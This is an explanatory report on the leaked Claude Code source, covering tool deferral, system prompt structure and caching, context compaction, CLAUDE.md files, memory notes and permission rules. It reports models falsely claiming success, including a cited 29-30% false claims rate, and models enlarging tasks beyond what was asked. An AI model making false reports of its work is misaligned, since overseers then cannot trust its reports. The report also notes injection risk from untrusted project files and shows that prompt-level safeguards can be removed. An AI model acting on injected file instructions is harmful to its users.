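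Deferred loading also makes the context rating for MCP servers, one of the four, out of date. A server takes up a lot of context if all its definitions load at the start. With deferral on, as it is by default, the model initially gets only their names, which may take up less space than the descriptions of skills. The better reason to keep MCP servers and skills separate is that a server lets the model act on an outside system, while a skill explains how to do a task.

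### Companies named in the source

Claude Code treats some companies' tools differently from others. Ong and Vikati, in *Claude Code's Leak*, searched the source for the names of outside companies and products and found more than 120. Their most important findings concern four kinds of special treatment:

- **Shorter display.** The harness recognises 489 MCP tool names and collapses their output into a brief summary. GitHub's tools make up the largest group, with 56 entries. Output from other tools appears in full, which can fill the terminal.
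- **Preapproved websites.** A list of 89 entries, mostly programming documentation, covers sites that the web-fetching tool can read without further permission.
- **Hosted connections.** The source marks six services, including Slack, Gmail and Google Drive, as available through Anthropic's own servers. Users can sign in without setting up an MCP server themselves.
- **Installation tips.** If a project uses the hosting company Vercel, Claude Code suggests installing Vercel's plugin. No other outside company gets such a tip.

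The search also turned up code that detects where Claude Code is running, with labels for 29 platforms, and code that recognises seven services for routing AI requests. Both are for Anthropic's usage statistics.

Ong and Vikati say that none of this changes which tools Claude recommends, but they also suggest that Claude can consult preapproved documentation while comparing products, which could affect a recommendation. They didn't test either claim. They offer what sounds like paid help to companies that want to know where they stand with coding agents, so they have a reason to make these lists seem important. The counts are easy to check against the code.

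The quoted code for the display list checks only a tool's name and ignores the server it came from. A small company could apparently get the same compact display by giving its search tool a name already on the list, such as `search_issues`.

Two settings open to every MCP server probably matter more, because they affect whether the model finds a tool at all. `anthropic/alwaysLoad` exempts a tool from deferral, so the prompt includes its full definition from the start. `anthropic/searchHint` adds a phrase to the tool, and ToolSearch gives a match in that phrase twice the weight of a match in the description. But if every company set `alwaysLoad` on all its tools, the prompt would fill up again and deferral would save nothing.

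## The system prompt: what Claude is told and how the text is put together

In every call to the model, the system prompt sits between the tool definitions and the conversation. Claude Code builds it with a function called getSystemPrompt, which combines named sections and leaves out the ones that don't apply, and no single file contains the whole text.

Much of the wording of Claude Code's instructions was known before the leak. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) compared two versions of them using text that anyone could see while the program ran. Version 2.0 gave the model 169 lines of system prompt and 851 lines of tool text. The leak added the logic behind the text, including which users get which sections and why the sections come in that order.

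### Seven sections, a marker and the rest

According to *System Prompt Architecture*, a chapter of an online guide to the source, the prompt opens with seven sections:

1. **Introduction.** Claude is an agent that helps with software engineering.
2. **System rules.** How tools, permissions and compaction work, and what to do about hostile instructions hidden in files or web pages.
3. **Doing tasks.** How to approach coding work.
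4. **Acting with care.** When to check with the user first.
5. **Using tools.** Which tool to choose.
6. **Tone and style.** No emojis unless the user asks, for example.
7. **Output efficiency.** How much to write.

A marker, `__SYSTEM_PROMPT_DYNAMIC_BOUNDARY__`, comes next, and the harness removes it before sending the prompt. Up to 13 more sections follow, covering things that differ between sessions, such as the working directory, the user's preferred language, memory, and instructions from connected MCP servers. Some are only for Anthropic's staff or for experimental features, which probably explains why Barbaste and colleagues count 12 to 15 sections in all, although the code defines 20.

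The harness builds 12 of the 13 later sections once and reuses them until the user clears or compacts the conversation. It rebuilds only the MCP instructions every time, because a server can connect or disconnect during a session. A developer who wants another section rebuilt every time has to call a function named `DANGEROUS_uncachedSystemPromptSection` and give a written reason. The program never uses the reason, but a colleague reviewing the code will see it.

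Users can also replace the default prompt with their own using `--system-prompt`, or add text to the end of it using `--append-system-prompt`. *How Claude Code Builds a System Prompt* (2026) lists every section and when it is included, and shows that a custom output style can remove the section on coding work.

### What the marker saves

Anthropic's servers can reuse a cached opening of the system prompt across all Claude Code users, as long as the text is identical. A marker shows the harness where this shareable text ends. Each yes-or-no condition above the marker would double the number of possible openings. barazany.dev's *The 5-Hour Quota, Boris's Tweet, and What the Source Code Actually Reveals* (2026) gives the example of five conditions producing 32 versions, most of which might never be reused. Anthropic's developers therefore moved session-specific guidance below the marker.

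The opening still has a few variants. For example, a custom output style changes the introduction, and Anthropic staff get different wording in several sections. The tool definitions must also match for users to share a cache, because they come before the system prompt. If MCP tools load in full, the harness shares the cache only within an organisation, not worldwide.

barazany.dev also says that text below the marker isn't cached at all, which is misleading. Users don't share that text with each other, but Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the documentation for developers, explains that a cache entry covers everything before the point where it ends. An entry that ends in the conversation therefore includes the whole system prompt, and the same user's next call can reuse it.

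Suppose the fixed opening is 11,000 tokens long and a session makes 50 calls, close enough together that the cache never expires. The length is a rough one. *Cache Architecture and Breakpoint Design*, another chapter of the guide, gives it for the system prompt, but a comment in the source gives the same figure for the tool definitions. At the prices in Anthropic's documentation and in Anthropic's *Pricing*, the opening alone would cost:

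| | Claude Opus 4.6 (current at the leak) | Claude Opus 5.5 (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| No caching | $2.75 | $2.20 |
| Cache works after the first call | $0.34 | $0.16 |
| Opening changes before every call | $3.44 | $2.75 |

With a working cache on Opus 4.6, the first call writes 11,000 tokens at $6.25 per million, or about 7 cents. The other 49 calls read 539,000 tokens in total at $0.50 per million, or about 27 cents. If the opening changes every time, caching costs more than not caching, because every call is billed at the higher write price and none at the discounted read price.

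Most of this saving comes from reuse within one session. If another user's call has already stored the opening, the first call costs about half a cent instead of 7 cents. That saves about 6 cents per session, or about $63,000 over a million sessions at list prices, which is little for any one customer but worth some effort for the company that serves them all.

A change late in a long session costs more. If 100,000 tokens of conversation follow the changed text, reprocessing them on the next Opus 4.6 call costs 63 cents, compared with 5 cents to read them from the cache. On Opus 4.6, writing a token to the five-minute cache costs 12.5 times as much as reading one. That ratio has grown since the leak, to 25 on Opus 5.5 and 50 on Claude Fable 5.2.

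### What breaks the cache

*Cache Break Detection System* describes a 728-line detector that Anthropic wrote to find out why cache reads fail. Before each call, the detector records the prompt, the tool definitions, the model and other settings, and compares them with those of the previous call. After the reply, it checks how many tokens came from the cache. If that number has fallen by more than 5% and by at least 2,000 tokens, the detector reports a break and lists what changed. Like much else in the source, it is behind a build flag.

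The results seem to have guided the fixes. According to comments in the code, 77% of changes to tool definitions involved a single tool's description, with no tools added or removed, and about 90% of cache breaks came from Anthropic's servers when nothing had changed on the user's machine and the cache hadn't expired. Changes to the harness wouldn't prevent these server-side breaks, which could happen if, for instance, a server dropped the entry or the request went to a different machine.

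*Cache Optimization Patterns* and the two chapters on the prompt and the cache describe how the code avoids many of the others:

| Event | What would change | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|
| Midnight passes | The date in the prompt | Keeps the old date and normally adds the new one at the end of the conversation |
| New types of subagent become available | The Agent tool's description | Can put the list in a message instead |
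| Users have different temporary folders | The Bash tool's description | Writes `$TMPDIR` in place of the folder's path |
| Anthropic flips a feature flag mid-session | Tool definitions | Reuses the definitions from the first call |
| The user switches auto mode on, then off | A header sent with the request | Keeps sending the header |
| The user sets a token target | A section about the target | Always includes wording that works with or without one |

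The last fix was to reword the section on token targets. Claude Code used to add this section when a user set a target and remove it afterwards, and each change invalidated about 20,000 cached tokens. The section now begins "When the user specifies a token target", so it can stay in the prompt permanently.

The list of subagents was a much bigger problem. According to a comment in the source, it accounted for about 10.2% of all the tokens Claude Code users wrote to the cache. The fix was off by default, though Anthropic could turn it on from its servers. The leak doesn't show how many users had the fix, but *Cache Optimization Patterns*, which quotes this code, treats the problem as eliminated.

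*System Prompt Architecture* describes a more extreme case, in which one misplaced condition above the marker cut the cache hit rate from 95% to below 10%. It refers to two internal code changes but quotes no code to support the percentages, so these are less certain than the other figures here.

Some of these fixes give the model slightly worse information. In a stripped-down mode that can't add messages at the end, the model has the wrong date after midnight. The developers concluded in a comment that "stale wins", since updating the date would mean reprocessing almost the entire conversation. That's an easy choice for most coding tasks, though a model writing a dated changelog could use the wrong date.

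Users can still break the cache themselves. Anthropic's Claude Code manual also has a page called *Prompt caching*, which in November 2026 listed switching models and turning on fast mode among the causes. Compaction also discards the cached conversation, but normally keeps the cached system prompt. Anthropic has removed at least one cause since the snapshot. On its newest models, most users can now change the model's effort level without losing the cache.

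### What the prompt asks for

Most of the rules address habits that make a coding agent annoying or risky to work with:

- **Don't enlarge the task.** "Don't add features, refactor code, or make 'improvements' beyond what was asked."
- **Read first.** In general, the model should not propose changes to code that it hasn't read.
- **Prefer dedicated tools to the shell.** The model should open a file with Read, for example, instead of a Bash command.
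- **Don't commit unless asked.** "NEVER commit changes unless the user explicitly asks you to." A commit records changes in the project's history.
- **Check before risky actions.** The model can edit files and run tests freely, but it should ask before doing something that is hard to undo or affects other people.
- **Keep it short.** "Go straight to the point."

The stated reason for the rule about tools is that dedicated tools let the user "better understand and review your work". A request to edit one line of auth.ts is easier to check than a shell command that rewrites the file. The edit request also gives the harness a clearly labelled action to check, although this reason isn't in the prompt.

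Under these rules, Claude should handle the failing test in auth.test.ts by reading the test and the code, fixing the bug, running the test and reporting briefly. It shouldn't tidy the rest of auth.ts or commit the fix.

Barbaste and colleagues found warnings against enlarging the task in six of the eleven harnesses, in very similar words, so the habit of doing more than was asked is probably common among language models, not peculiar to Claude. The rule against unrequested commits has been less stable. In April 2026, every prompt in their study that mentioned git included it. By July, OpenAI's newest prompts for Codex had dropped it, and Mistral's Vibe had begun giving its model instructions for committing. They think developers delete such rules as they come to trust their models more. If so, a prompt partly shows which mistakes its developers still expected when they wrote it.

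### Rules for Anthropic's own staff

Some well-known instructions from the leak never went to customers. The source has separate wording for Anthropic's employees:

| Subject | Customers | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Style | "Be extra concise" | Write for a person who can't see most of the tool calls |
| Length | No numbers | At most 25 words between tool calls, and 100 in the final reply unless the task needs more |
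| Comments in code | No equivalent rule | None by default, unless the reason for the code isn't obvious |
| Reporting success | No equivalent rule | Never claim that all tests pass when the output shows failures |

The system prompt for Anthropic staff may also include extra text that adjusts the behaviour of internal models. Claude Code omits this text in undercover mode, which hides Anthropic's involvement in outside projects.

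These conditions are easy to miss in the code. When Barbaste and colleagues rechecked the source for their July edition, they established that the word limits were only for staff. They describe the limits as an A/B experiment, meaning Anthropic was comparing results with and without them, and say that the rule about false success also went to internal builds first. Customers may have since received the limits or the rule, but the snapshot can't show that.

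Customers would want the rule about false success as much as anyone, so the most likely reason for withholding it is caution. A model sternly warned against false claims might start hedging good results, and Anthropic can find out whether this happens more easily with its own engineers.

### Performance figures in the comments

Anthropic may have had a specific reason to test that rule. Value the Markets' *Anthropic Unintentionally Reveals Claude Code Source Code in Security Breach* reports that the code gave a false claims rate of 29% to 30% for the latest version of a model called Capybara, up from 16.7% earlier. The rate had nearly doubled, though Value the Markets calls the increase slight. The article also mentions an "assertiveness counterweight" meant to stop the model from reworking a user's code too aggressively.

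Judging by its name, the rate measured how often the model made false statements, perhaps about its own work. Nobody outside Anthropic knows what counted as a false claim, who or what did the grading, or which tasks the model was working on. If Anthropic chose tasks that often lead a model to make false claims, 30% would be far above the rate in everyday use. The two versions also may not have been given the same test.

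Without the tasks and scoring that a public benchmark would publish, outsiders can't run the same test on models from OpenAI or Google, so they can't tell from the 30% whether Capybara was more or less honest than those models. The figure does suggest that newer versions don't improve in every respect, and that Anthropic was tracking this.

A bug in the harness can easily distort such a number. Claude Code has a tool called StructuredOutput, which returns answers in the format a workflow needs. When developers began reusing tool definitions to protect the cache, the harness sometimes gave the model the format from an earlier workflow. According to a comment that *Cache Optimization Patterns* quotes, the error rate rose from 5.4% to 51%. Someone who saw only the 51% might have blamed the model for the harness bug.

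### No instructions to refuse

Barbaste and colleagues report that none of the eleven prompts tells the model to refuse harmful requests. The closest they found were warnings about operational risks, such as destructive git commands and exposed passwords, and a note in OpenCode's prompt about how to word a refusal without preaching. They attribute this to harness developers relying on the model's training, and on any checks the model's provider applies, to handle misuse.

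This makes sense for Anthropic, which both trains the model and writes the harness. A refusal that depended on the system prompt would also be easy to remove, since anyone can replace the prompt with `--system-prompt`. But this explanation is an inference.

The finding needs checking because copies of Claude Code's prompt that users extracted during 2025 included a line telling the model to refuse to write malicious code. Either Anthropic had removed the line by March 2026 or the study overlooked it. Even if the line was gone, the model could still refuse requests without being told to.

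### Instructions and mechanisms

Everything in the system prompt is an instruction. The model usually follows it, but can misinterpret it, stop following it in a long session or give more weight to something else. A mechanism is code that takes effect whatever the model writes. Barbaste and colleagues conclude that prompt text is "a behavioral wish, not a mechanism", citing OpenCode's edit tool. The tool comes with a warning that it will fail if the model hasn't read the file, but they found no code that checks this.

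Several of Claude Code's instructions have a possible mechanism to go with them:

| Aim | Instruction | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Short replies | "Be extra concise" | A limit on output tokens |
| No unwanted commits | Never commit unless asked | A permission rule that blocks `git commit` |
| No use of a certain tool | Prefer a different tool | Removing the tool from the list |
| No false claims of success | Never claim that failing tests pass | A stop hook that runs the tests |

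The mechanisms are more reliable but cruder. A token limit cuts off a long answer even when the user needs all of it, and a rule against `git commit` also blocks the commits that the user wants. Other instructions have no obvious equivalent mechanism. No simple check can determine whether a change to auth.ts goes "beyond what was asked", because that depends on what the user meant.

A user who replaces Claude Code's system prompt with a single line removes the default advice about commits, risky actions and concise answers, but the permission checks still run.

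There is some evidence that prompts affect performance less than the attention they get would suggest. Barbaste and colleagues cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues, who had software improve a coding harness automatically and then tested which changes had helped. New tools, long-term memory and middleware (code that runs between the steps of the loop) raised the score on SWE-bench, but changes to the system prompt alone did not. SWE-bench checks whether the fix works, though, and most of Claude Code's instructions have other aims, such as preventing unrequested commits and keeping replies short.

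## Context and memory: what the model is allowed to remember

The system prompt takes up only a small part of the context window. File contents, command output and the model's own replies soon take up more. Liu and colleagues conclude that Claude Code treats the window as its scarcest resource. A user can pay for more calls or wait longer for an answer, but the model can't use details from a file once they no longer fit in the window.

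Much of Claude Code's design is easier to understand as a way to save space in the context window. This is why the model at first sees only the names of some tools, and a subagent returns only its final answer. Other agents may ration something else, such as the number of model calls, or keep a separate scratchpad so that less depends on the conversation.

### Five ways to shrink a conversation

Before each model call, the harness can apply five reductions, in this order:

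| Stage | What the model loses | Cost | Can the model get it back? | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-result limits | Most of a very large output | Saving a file | Yes, by reading the file | Always on |
| Snip | The oldest messages | Almost nothing | No | Feature flag |
| Microcompact | Old tool results | No model call, but it can spoil the cache | Usually, by running the tool again | Feature flags |
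| Context collapse | Stretches of history, replaced by summaries | Producing the summaries | Not by itself, though the harness keeps the originals | Feature flag |
| Auto-compact | Most of the conversation, replaced by one summary | Usually a long model call | Only what it can reread or redo | On by default, and users can turn it off |

The harness applies the milder reductions first and requests a full summary only if they don't free enough space. All five change what the model sees, but the session's record on disk keeps the original messages.

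**Tool-result limits.** Each tool has its own limit on result size, and all the results sent back to the model in one message share a limit of 200,000 characters, or about 50,000 tokens, according to *Chapter 11* of an online book about the source.

**Snip** drops old messages. The harness works out the size of a conversation from the token count that came with the last reply, which still includes the messages snip has just removed. Snip therefore has to separately report how many tokens it removed, or auto-compact could start too early.

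**Microcompact.** This stage clears old results from file, search, shell and web tools and leaves the note "[Old tool result content cleared]". The model has usually finished with those results. The difficulty is the prompt cache. *Claude Code's Compaction Engine* points out that a deletion which invalidates the cache could cost more than it saves. Anthropic's developers wrote two ways around this:

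- After 60 minutes without a reply, the cache has certainly expired, so the harness can clear everything except the five most recent results. This was off by default, but Anthropic could turn it on from its servers.
- During an active session, the harness leaves its own messages alone and asks Anthropic's servers to delete the results from their cached copy. *Context & Autocompact* marks this method as available only to Anthropic's staff.

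With the default settings, microcompact probably did nothing for an ordinary customer. *Context Compaction in Claude Code* describes a related rule that, after an hour's break, keeps only the model's stored reasoning from the latest turn.

With **context collapse**, the harness keeps the full history and swaps in summaries only when it prepares the text for the model. A comment in the source calls the result "a read-time projection". Because the original messages remain, this is the easiest of the summarising methods to reverse.

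**Auto-compact.** The harness prompts the model to summarise the conversation under nine headings, including the user's requests, every message the user wrote, files and code, errors, unfinished tasks and the current work. The model first drafts a chronological analysis of the conversation, which the harness discards to save space. According to *Chapter 9* of the same book, the harness then rereads up to five important files, at up to 5,000 tokens each, because a summary doesn't reliably preserve a file's contents.

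Auto-compact first tries to use notes the harness already has, which sometimes lets it skip the summary call. A background process called session memory starts taking these notes once a conversation reaches 10,000 tokens and updates them as the work continues. *Chapter 24* gives their limit as 12,000 tokens.

Other readers divide the stages differently. *Inside Claude Code's Source Code* counts four and puts context collapse last. sam-saffron-jarvis, in *Claude Code — Compaction Deep Dive*, found five mechanisms in the compressed code of version 2.1.68, but two of those were manual compaction and compaction inside subagents.

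A normal session doesn't pass through all five stages. Three depended on feature flags, and context collapse turned auto-compact off. For many customers, the system probably just limited large outputs and, much later, produced a summary.

### A 200,000-token window fills up

The harness doesn't wait for the window to fill before it summarises. It sets aside 20,000 tokens for the summary and another 13,000 as a buffer:

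```
  200,000   full context window
-  20,000   room to write the summary
= 180,000   effective window
-  13,000   buffer
= 167,000   auto-compact starts
```

The buffer leaves room for text that arrives between the check and the summary, such as the output of one more command. The 20,000-token figure is based on a measurement, recorded in a source comment, that 99.99% of summaries fit within 17,387 tokens.

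Suppose the failing test in auth.test.ts leads to a long repair of the whole login system. These token counts are illustrative, but the thresholds come from the code:

1. **20,000 tokens.** The session starts with the system prompt, tool definitions, project instructions and request.
2. **70,000 tokens.** The model runs ten searches in one reply, and each returns 25,000 characters. Together they would add about 62,500 tokens, but the shared limit holds them to about 50,000.
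3. **130,000 tokens.** The user goes to lunch for 70 minutes. If Anthropic has turned on the idle rule, microcompact clears the older tool results. If those held 50,000 tokens, the conversation drops to 80,000.
4. **147,000 tokens.** Work continues, and the conversation passes the warning threshold.
5. **167,000 tokens.** Auto-compact replaces the conversation with a summary. With 20,000 tokens of fixed material, a 10,000-token summary and 25,000 tokens of reread files, the next call starts at about 55,000.

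The user then has about 112,000 tokens before the next summary. If Snip were on, it might delay that summary by dropping the oldest messages.

Context collapse would change the last step. It starts condensing the history at 90% of the effective window, or 162,000 tokens, and blocks at 95%, or 171,000. Auto-compact's trigger falls between those thresholds, so if both mechanisms were running, auto-compact could discard the detail that context collapse was about to preserve. The developers therefore made them alternatives.

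On a 1-million-token window, the same subtraction puts the trigger at 967,000 tokens, so a user with a newer model might work all day without reaching it. Users can set the trigger earlier than the default, but not later.

### What the comments measured

Several comments explain why a limit exists, and they include figures from real use that an outsider couldn't have collected.

Some conversations contained too much material that a summary couldn't shorten, so compaction failed and the harness tried again on every pass. On 10 March 2026, a developer noted that 1,279 sessions had each had at least 50 compaction failures in a row. One session had 3,272. The failures wasted about 250,000 calls a day. The harness now stops trying after three consecutive failures, but users can still run `/compact` themselves.

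Another comment explains why the summary request so forcefully forbids tool use. The model gets only one reply to write the summary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a tool call instead 2.79% of the time, so the summary attempt failed.

The January 2026 experiment was about cost. A flag decided whether the summary call could reuse the main conversation's prompt cache. Without reuse, the calls had a "98% cache miss", according to the comment, and accounted for about 0.76% of all the tokens Claude Code users wrote to the cache. That is much less than the 10.2% caused by the changing list of subagents, but reusing the cache is an easy improvement because the summary call needs the same conversation anyway.

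These figures measure failures and spending, but not how often a summary left out something the model later needed, which would be a better test of whether compaction works.

### CLAUDE.md: instructions from outside Anthropic

Instructions that a user types into the conversation can disappear in a summary. CLAUDE.md files are a safer place for them. These are plain-text files that the harness loads at the start of a session, from four levels:

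| Level | Typical file | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Managed | `/etc/claude-code/CLAUDE.md` on Linux | A company's instructions for everyone on the machine |
| User | `~/.claude/CLAUDE.md` | One person's preferences for every project |
| Project | `CLAUDE.md` in the project | Instructions the team shares |
| Local | `CLAUDE.local.md` in the project | One person's private notes for that project |

The harness joins the files in this order, so the local file comes last. *Chapter 19* describes this as a priority system in which later files override earlier ones. This priority is weak, because the model sees all the files and must resolve conflicts itself. Anthropic warns in its documentation that Claude may pick between contradictory rules arbitrarily. The order also puts a company's instructions first, which should be the weakest position.

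Instruction files in subfolders load only when the model reads something in those folders. A team can also limit a rule to certain file types. The instructions for a payment system then take up no space while the model is fixing a login test. The harness warns about any instruction file over 40,000 characters, and Anthropic recommends fewer than 200 lines because the model follows longer files less reliably.

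Liu and colleagues traced the code and found that the harness adds this text as a user message at the start of the conversation. Anthropic's documentation confirms this, although *Chapter 19* says the text goes in the system prompt. No source gives the reason for the choice. Caching can't fully explain it, because the harness could have put the text in the part of the system prompt that users don't share. One possible reason is that a project's CLAUDE.md comes with the repository, so a stranger may have written it, and giving it the same standing as Anthropic's own instructions would be risky.

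In the text around CLAUDE.md files, the harness tells the model that the instructions "OVERRIDE any default behavior" and that it must follow them exactly. But HumanLayer's *Writing a good CLAUDE.md* reports that the harness also tells Claude to disregard material irrelevant to the task, and that a file full of such material makes Claude more likely to ignore the rest.

Claude Code doesn't enforce the instructions in CLAUDE.md, so Anthropic tells users to write a hook or a permission rule for anything that must always hold.

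After compaction, the harness rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md file from disk, so instructions there keep their exact wording, while instructions given in the chat may not. The harness reloads CLAUDE.md files in subfolders only when the model next reads something in those subfolders.

The snapshot ignored AGENTS.md, which several rival agents use as their equivalent of CLAUDE.md. On 18 September 2026, version 2.1.277 began reading AGENTS.md in projects that have no CLAUDE.md, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code changelog*.

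### Notes the model writes for itself

Claude Code also has auto memory, in which the model keeps its own notes between sessions. Anthropic added it in February 2026 and turned it on by default. If a user says that the login tests need a local database, the model can save that fact and use it the following week.

Each memory is a small text file with a header that gives its name, a one-line description and one of four types: facts about the user, feedback on the model's work, project information, or pointers to outside systems. An index called MEMORY.md lists the files. The harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of the index in each session, whichever limit comes first. The 25 KB limit exists because someone's index had reached 197 KB without exceeding 200 lines.

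The model can write these notes as it works. The snapshot also contains a background agent, controlled by a flag, that checks after each turn for things worth saving. It can read widely but write only to the memory folder, and it skips the turn if the main model has already saved something.

Finding the right note later takes another model call:

1. The harness reads the first 30 lines of each memory file, up to the 200 most recently changed files.
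2. A model compares the headers with the current task and picks up to five files.
3. The harness adds those files to the conversation.

Many other systems would use vector search here, which turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and looks for passages with similar numbers. This can find one relevant entry in a huge collection, but it needs an index, and a user can't easily tell why one passage matched and another didn't.

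With Claude Code's method, a user can open the memory folder, see the same descriptions as the model and rewrite a bad one. The drawbacks are an extra model call and a dependence on those descriptions. If the note about the test database is in a file described as "miscellaneous", the model may never choose that file, and if it does, it gets the whole file for one line. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a few dozen short notes. The method would work less well for thousands, since the harness ignores all but the newest 200 files.

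Anthropic's documentation describes a simpler method, in which Claude sees the index and opens files with its ordinary file reader. The two methods can coexist, but the documentation doesn't mention the separate selection step.

Rival harnesses search code in a similar way. Barbaste and colleagues found that none of the eleven harnesses they studied uses embeddings to search a codebase. The harnesses differ more in how they handle memory. OpenClaw, for instance, can combine vector and keyword search over its notes.

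### autoDream: tidying the notes

Notes from different weeks start to contradict each other. One file might list Express as the project's framework, while another describes a move to Fastify "yesterday". Claude Code wouldn't need autoDream if the layered memory resolved all conflicts between the agent's memory and the actual files, as *Inside Claude Code* says it does.

autoDream is a background agent that reorganises the notes. It starts only if the user's settings or a server flag allow it, at least 24 hours have passed since the last run, and the user has worked in at least five other sessions since then. A lock file stops two copies from running at once. *How Claude Dreams* points out that the file's modification time also serves as the record of the last run, so the harness needs no database for it.

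The agent then works through four phases:

1. It looks over the memory folder and its index.
2. It searches logs and past sessions for new information.
3. It merges duplicates, corrects notes that have turned out to be wrong, and replaces words like "yesterday" with dates.
4. It removes stale entries and brings the index back within its limits.

It has the same restrictions as the note-taking agent, so it can't edit the user's project.

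*Inside Claude Code* presents autoDream as part of Kairos, an unreleased always-on agent. The code that *Chapter 24* quotes contradicts this, because autoDream does not start when Kairos is active; Kairos has its own version.

It is hard to tell whether autoDream has shipped, but *Claude Code Memory 2.0*, a video guide to the release before the leaked one (2.1.87), showed users how to turn it on from the memory menu. In the guide's demonstration, autoDream reduced 20 contradictory files to 7 in under two minutes. *Chapter 24* says users can also start it by hand with the `/dream` command, and Tessl presented it as Anthropic's way of dealing with stale and contradictory notes.

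Some Claude Code users had autoDream before the leak, but in mid-2026 Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code's memory didn't mention it. Anthropic (2026) did present "dreaming" publicly, but as part of Claude Managed Agents, a separate product. Vectorize's *Claude Code Memory* describes that version as a research preview.

The demonstration shows that autoDream can produce fewer files, but this doesn't mean the memory is better, because deleting accurate notes also makes the collection tidier. Nobody has published a test of how often accurate notes are deleted.

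### A record that only grows

The harness writes each session to a file in which each line records one event, such as a message, a tool result or a compaction. It adds new lines at the end and leaves earlier ones unchanged, apart from occasional clean-up. When auto-compact runs, the harness adds a marker and the summary and leaves the original messages in place.

This makes three things possible:

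- **Resuming.** The harness reads the file and rebuilds the conversation, so a user can close the terminal and continue the next day.
- **Branching.** The user starts a new session from an existing one and can try a different fix without losing the first attempt.
- **Rewinding.** The user goes back to an earlier point in the conversation. Claude Code also keeps separate snapshots of files, so it can undo edits to the project.

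A resumed session restores less than the record contains. If the harness had compacted the conversation, the model gets the summary instead of the original messages. The harness also doesn't restore permissions the user granted during the old session. Restoring file snapshots can't take back an email or undo a change to a remote database.

Plain text files need no extra software and are easy to inspect, copy and search for a phrase. They are worse than a database for questions that span sessions. To find every session that changed auth.ts, someone would have to search all the files and piece the answer together.

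### What users can't see

Liu and colleagues object that most of this compression is invisible to the user. Auto-compact leaves a readable summary and microcompact leaves a marker, but context collapse shows nothing. If the model proposes a fix that the user rejected an hour earlier, the user can't easily tell whether it misjudged the problem or lost the earlier discussion.

*Chapter 9* lists what summaries are most likely to lose: exact code changes, the reasons for rejecting an approach, and preferences the user mentioned once near the start. The loss is worst when a conversation is too long to summarise. The harness then discards the oldest messages and retries, up to three times, so the summary doesn't cover those messages at all.

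A user who suspects a gap can look up the original exchange in the record on disk, but that record shows what happened, which can differ considerably from what the model could still see. For example, when microcompact deletes results from the servers' cached copy, the messages on the user's machine don't change, so a file can appear to still be in the model's context when it isn't.

Liu and colleagues also predict that a model with a limited view of a project will duplicate code and break conventions more often. They cite a study of 807 repositories in which code became more complex after developers adopted Cursor, a rival tool. That fits the prediction, but the study didn't isolate the effect of lost context or examine Claude Code.

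Anthropic seems to have made compaction somewhat more visible since the leak. *Chapter 11* infers from event names in later versions that users may get a dialog before it starts. In the leaked version, users could already influence the summary by running `/compact` at a convenient moment with a note on what to keep, or by adding standing instructions for summaries to CLAUDE.md.

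## Permission rules: how the code decides whether an action may run

Unlike the instructions in CLAUDE.md, permission rules are enforceable: the harness checks them in code before it runs a tool call.

These checks handle authorisation, which is whether an action may run at all. Isolation limits what the action can reach while it runs. If a user approves `npm test`, the command is authorised, but the test suite is itself a program and could read private files elsewhere on the machine. Only isolation, such as a sandbox, would prevent that. Liu and colleagues point out that a command can pass the permission check and still run inside a sandbox, while a refused command never reaches the sandbox.

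Claude Code judges each action separately and offers a sandbox as an option, whereas SWE-Agent and OpenHands run everything inside a container and Aider relies on Git to undo bad changes. In *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, Soldani (2026) distinguishes between instructions, permission rules, sandboxing and operating-system isolation, and argues that people most often lose control of an agent by confusing them.

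### Allow, ask and deny

A permission rule names a tool and can add a pattern in brackets. *Rule System*, a chapter of an online guide to the source, describes several forms:

| Rule | What it matches |
|---|---|
| `Bash` | Every shell command |
| `Bash(npm install express)` | That exact command |
| `Bash(npm install:*)` | `npm install` with anything after it |
| `Bash(*test*)` | Any command containing "test" |
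| `mcp__github` | Every tool from the MCP server called github |

Each rule is an allow, ask or deny rule. The harness checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match. A more specific rule gets no priority.

Rules can come from eight sources, including the user's own settings, a project team's shared settings, company policy, command-line options and approvals during the session. The guides rank these sources differently. *Rule System* puts the user's settings first, the *Permission System* chapter of another guide puts company policy first, and *Inside Claude Code's Source Code* puts the current session first.

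The ranking matters less than this disagreement suggests. The harness checks the deny rules from every source before it considers any allow rule, so no allow rule can override a deny rule, even if the allow rule comes from a company and the deny rule from a user. If two allow rules match, the call may run regardless of their order. The ranking probably affects little more than which rule the harness reports as the reason for its decision. A company can use the `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` setting to make Claude Code ignore rules from users and projects.

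A project's settings file, like its CLAUDE.md, may come from a stranger. According to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026, the project's allow rules take effect only after the user accepts a dialog about trusting the folder. Its deny and ask rules apply immediately, since they can only restrict the agent.

### Three cases

Suppose a developer wants Claude to list files in Amazon's cloud storage but do nothing else with the Amazon account. The developer denies `Bash(aws *)` and allows `Bash(aws s3 ls)`. The listing command matches both rules, and the harness blocks it.

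Barbaste and colleagues describe the opposite choice in OpenCode, an open-source agent where the last matching rule wins. The developer could get the intended exception there by putting the narrow allow rule after the broad deny rule. This is more flexible, but someone has to keep track of the order. In Claude Code, a deny rule holds regardless of what anyone adds later, which suits rules that come from several files and people.

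The developer can still get close to the original aim by deleting the deny rule. Claude Code would then run the listing command and ask for approval before running other `aws` commands that could change something. In dontAsk mode, it would refuse those commands, along with everything else that needs approval.

When Claude tries to run `npm test` and the user has written no rules about npm, the code marks the call as "passthrough" and then changes that to "ask", according to *Permission Pipeline*, another online chapter about the source. The default is therefore to ask the user, although *Inside Claude Code's Source Code* describes the system as denying by default. If a background agent cannot show a prompt, the harness refuses the call unless a hook approves it.

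OpenCode allows most actions inside the project by default. Claude Code is stricter, but Anthropic's documentation lists some shell commands, such as `ls` and `cat`, that run without a prompt because they are read-only.

If a company adds `mcp__github` to its deny rules, Claude Code removes all of the GitHub MCP server's tools from the list it gives the model. Allowing one of them by name doesn't bring it back.

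A deny rule with a pattern, such as `Bash(rm *)`, leaves the shell tool in the list, and the harness blocks only the calls that match. Removing the GitHub tools doesn't block all access to GitHub, because the model could still request a shell command that contacts the site. The rules for Bash would determine whether that command runs.

### The seven modes

The permission mode decides what happens to calls that the rules leave open. Liu and colleagues found seven modes in the source:

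| Mode | Status in the snapshot | What happens to a call that would need approval |
|---|---|---|
| default | Public | The user decides |
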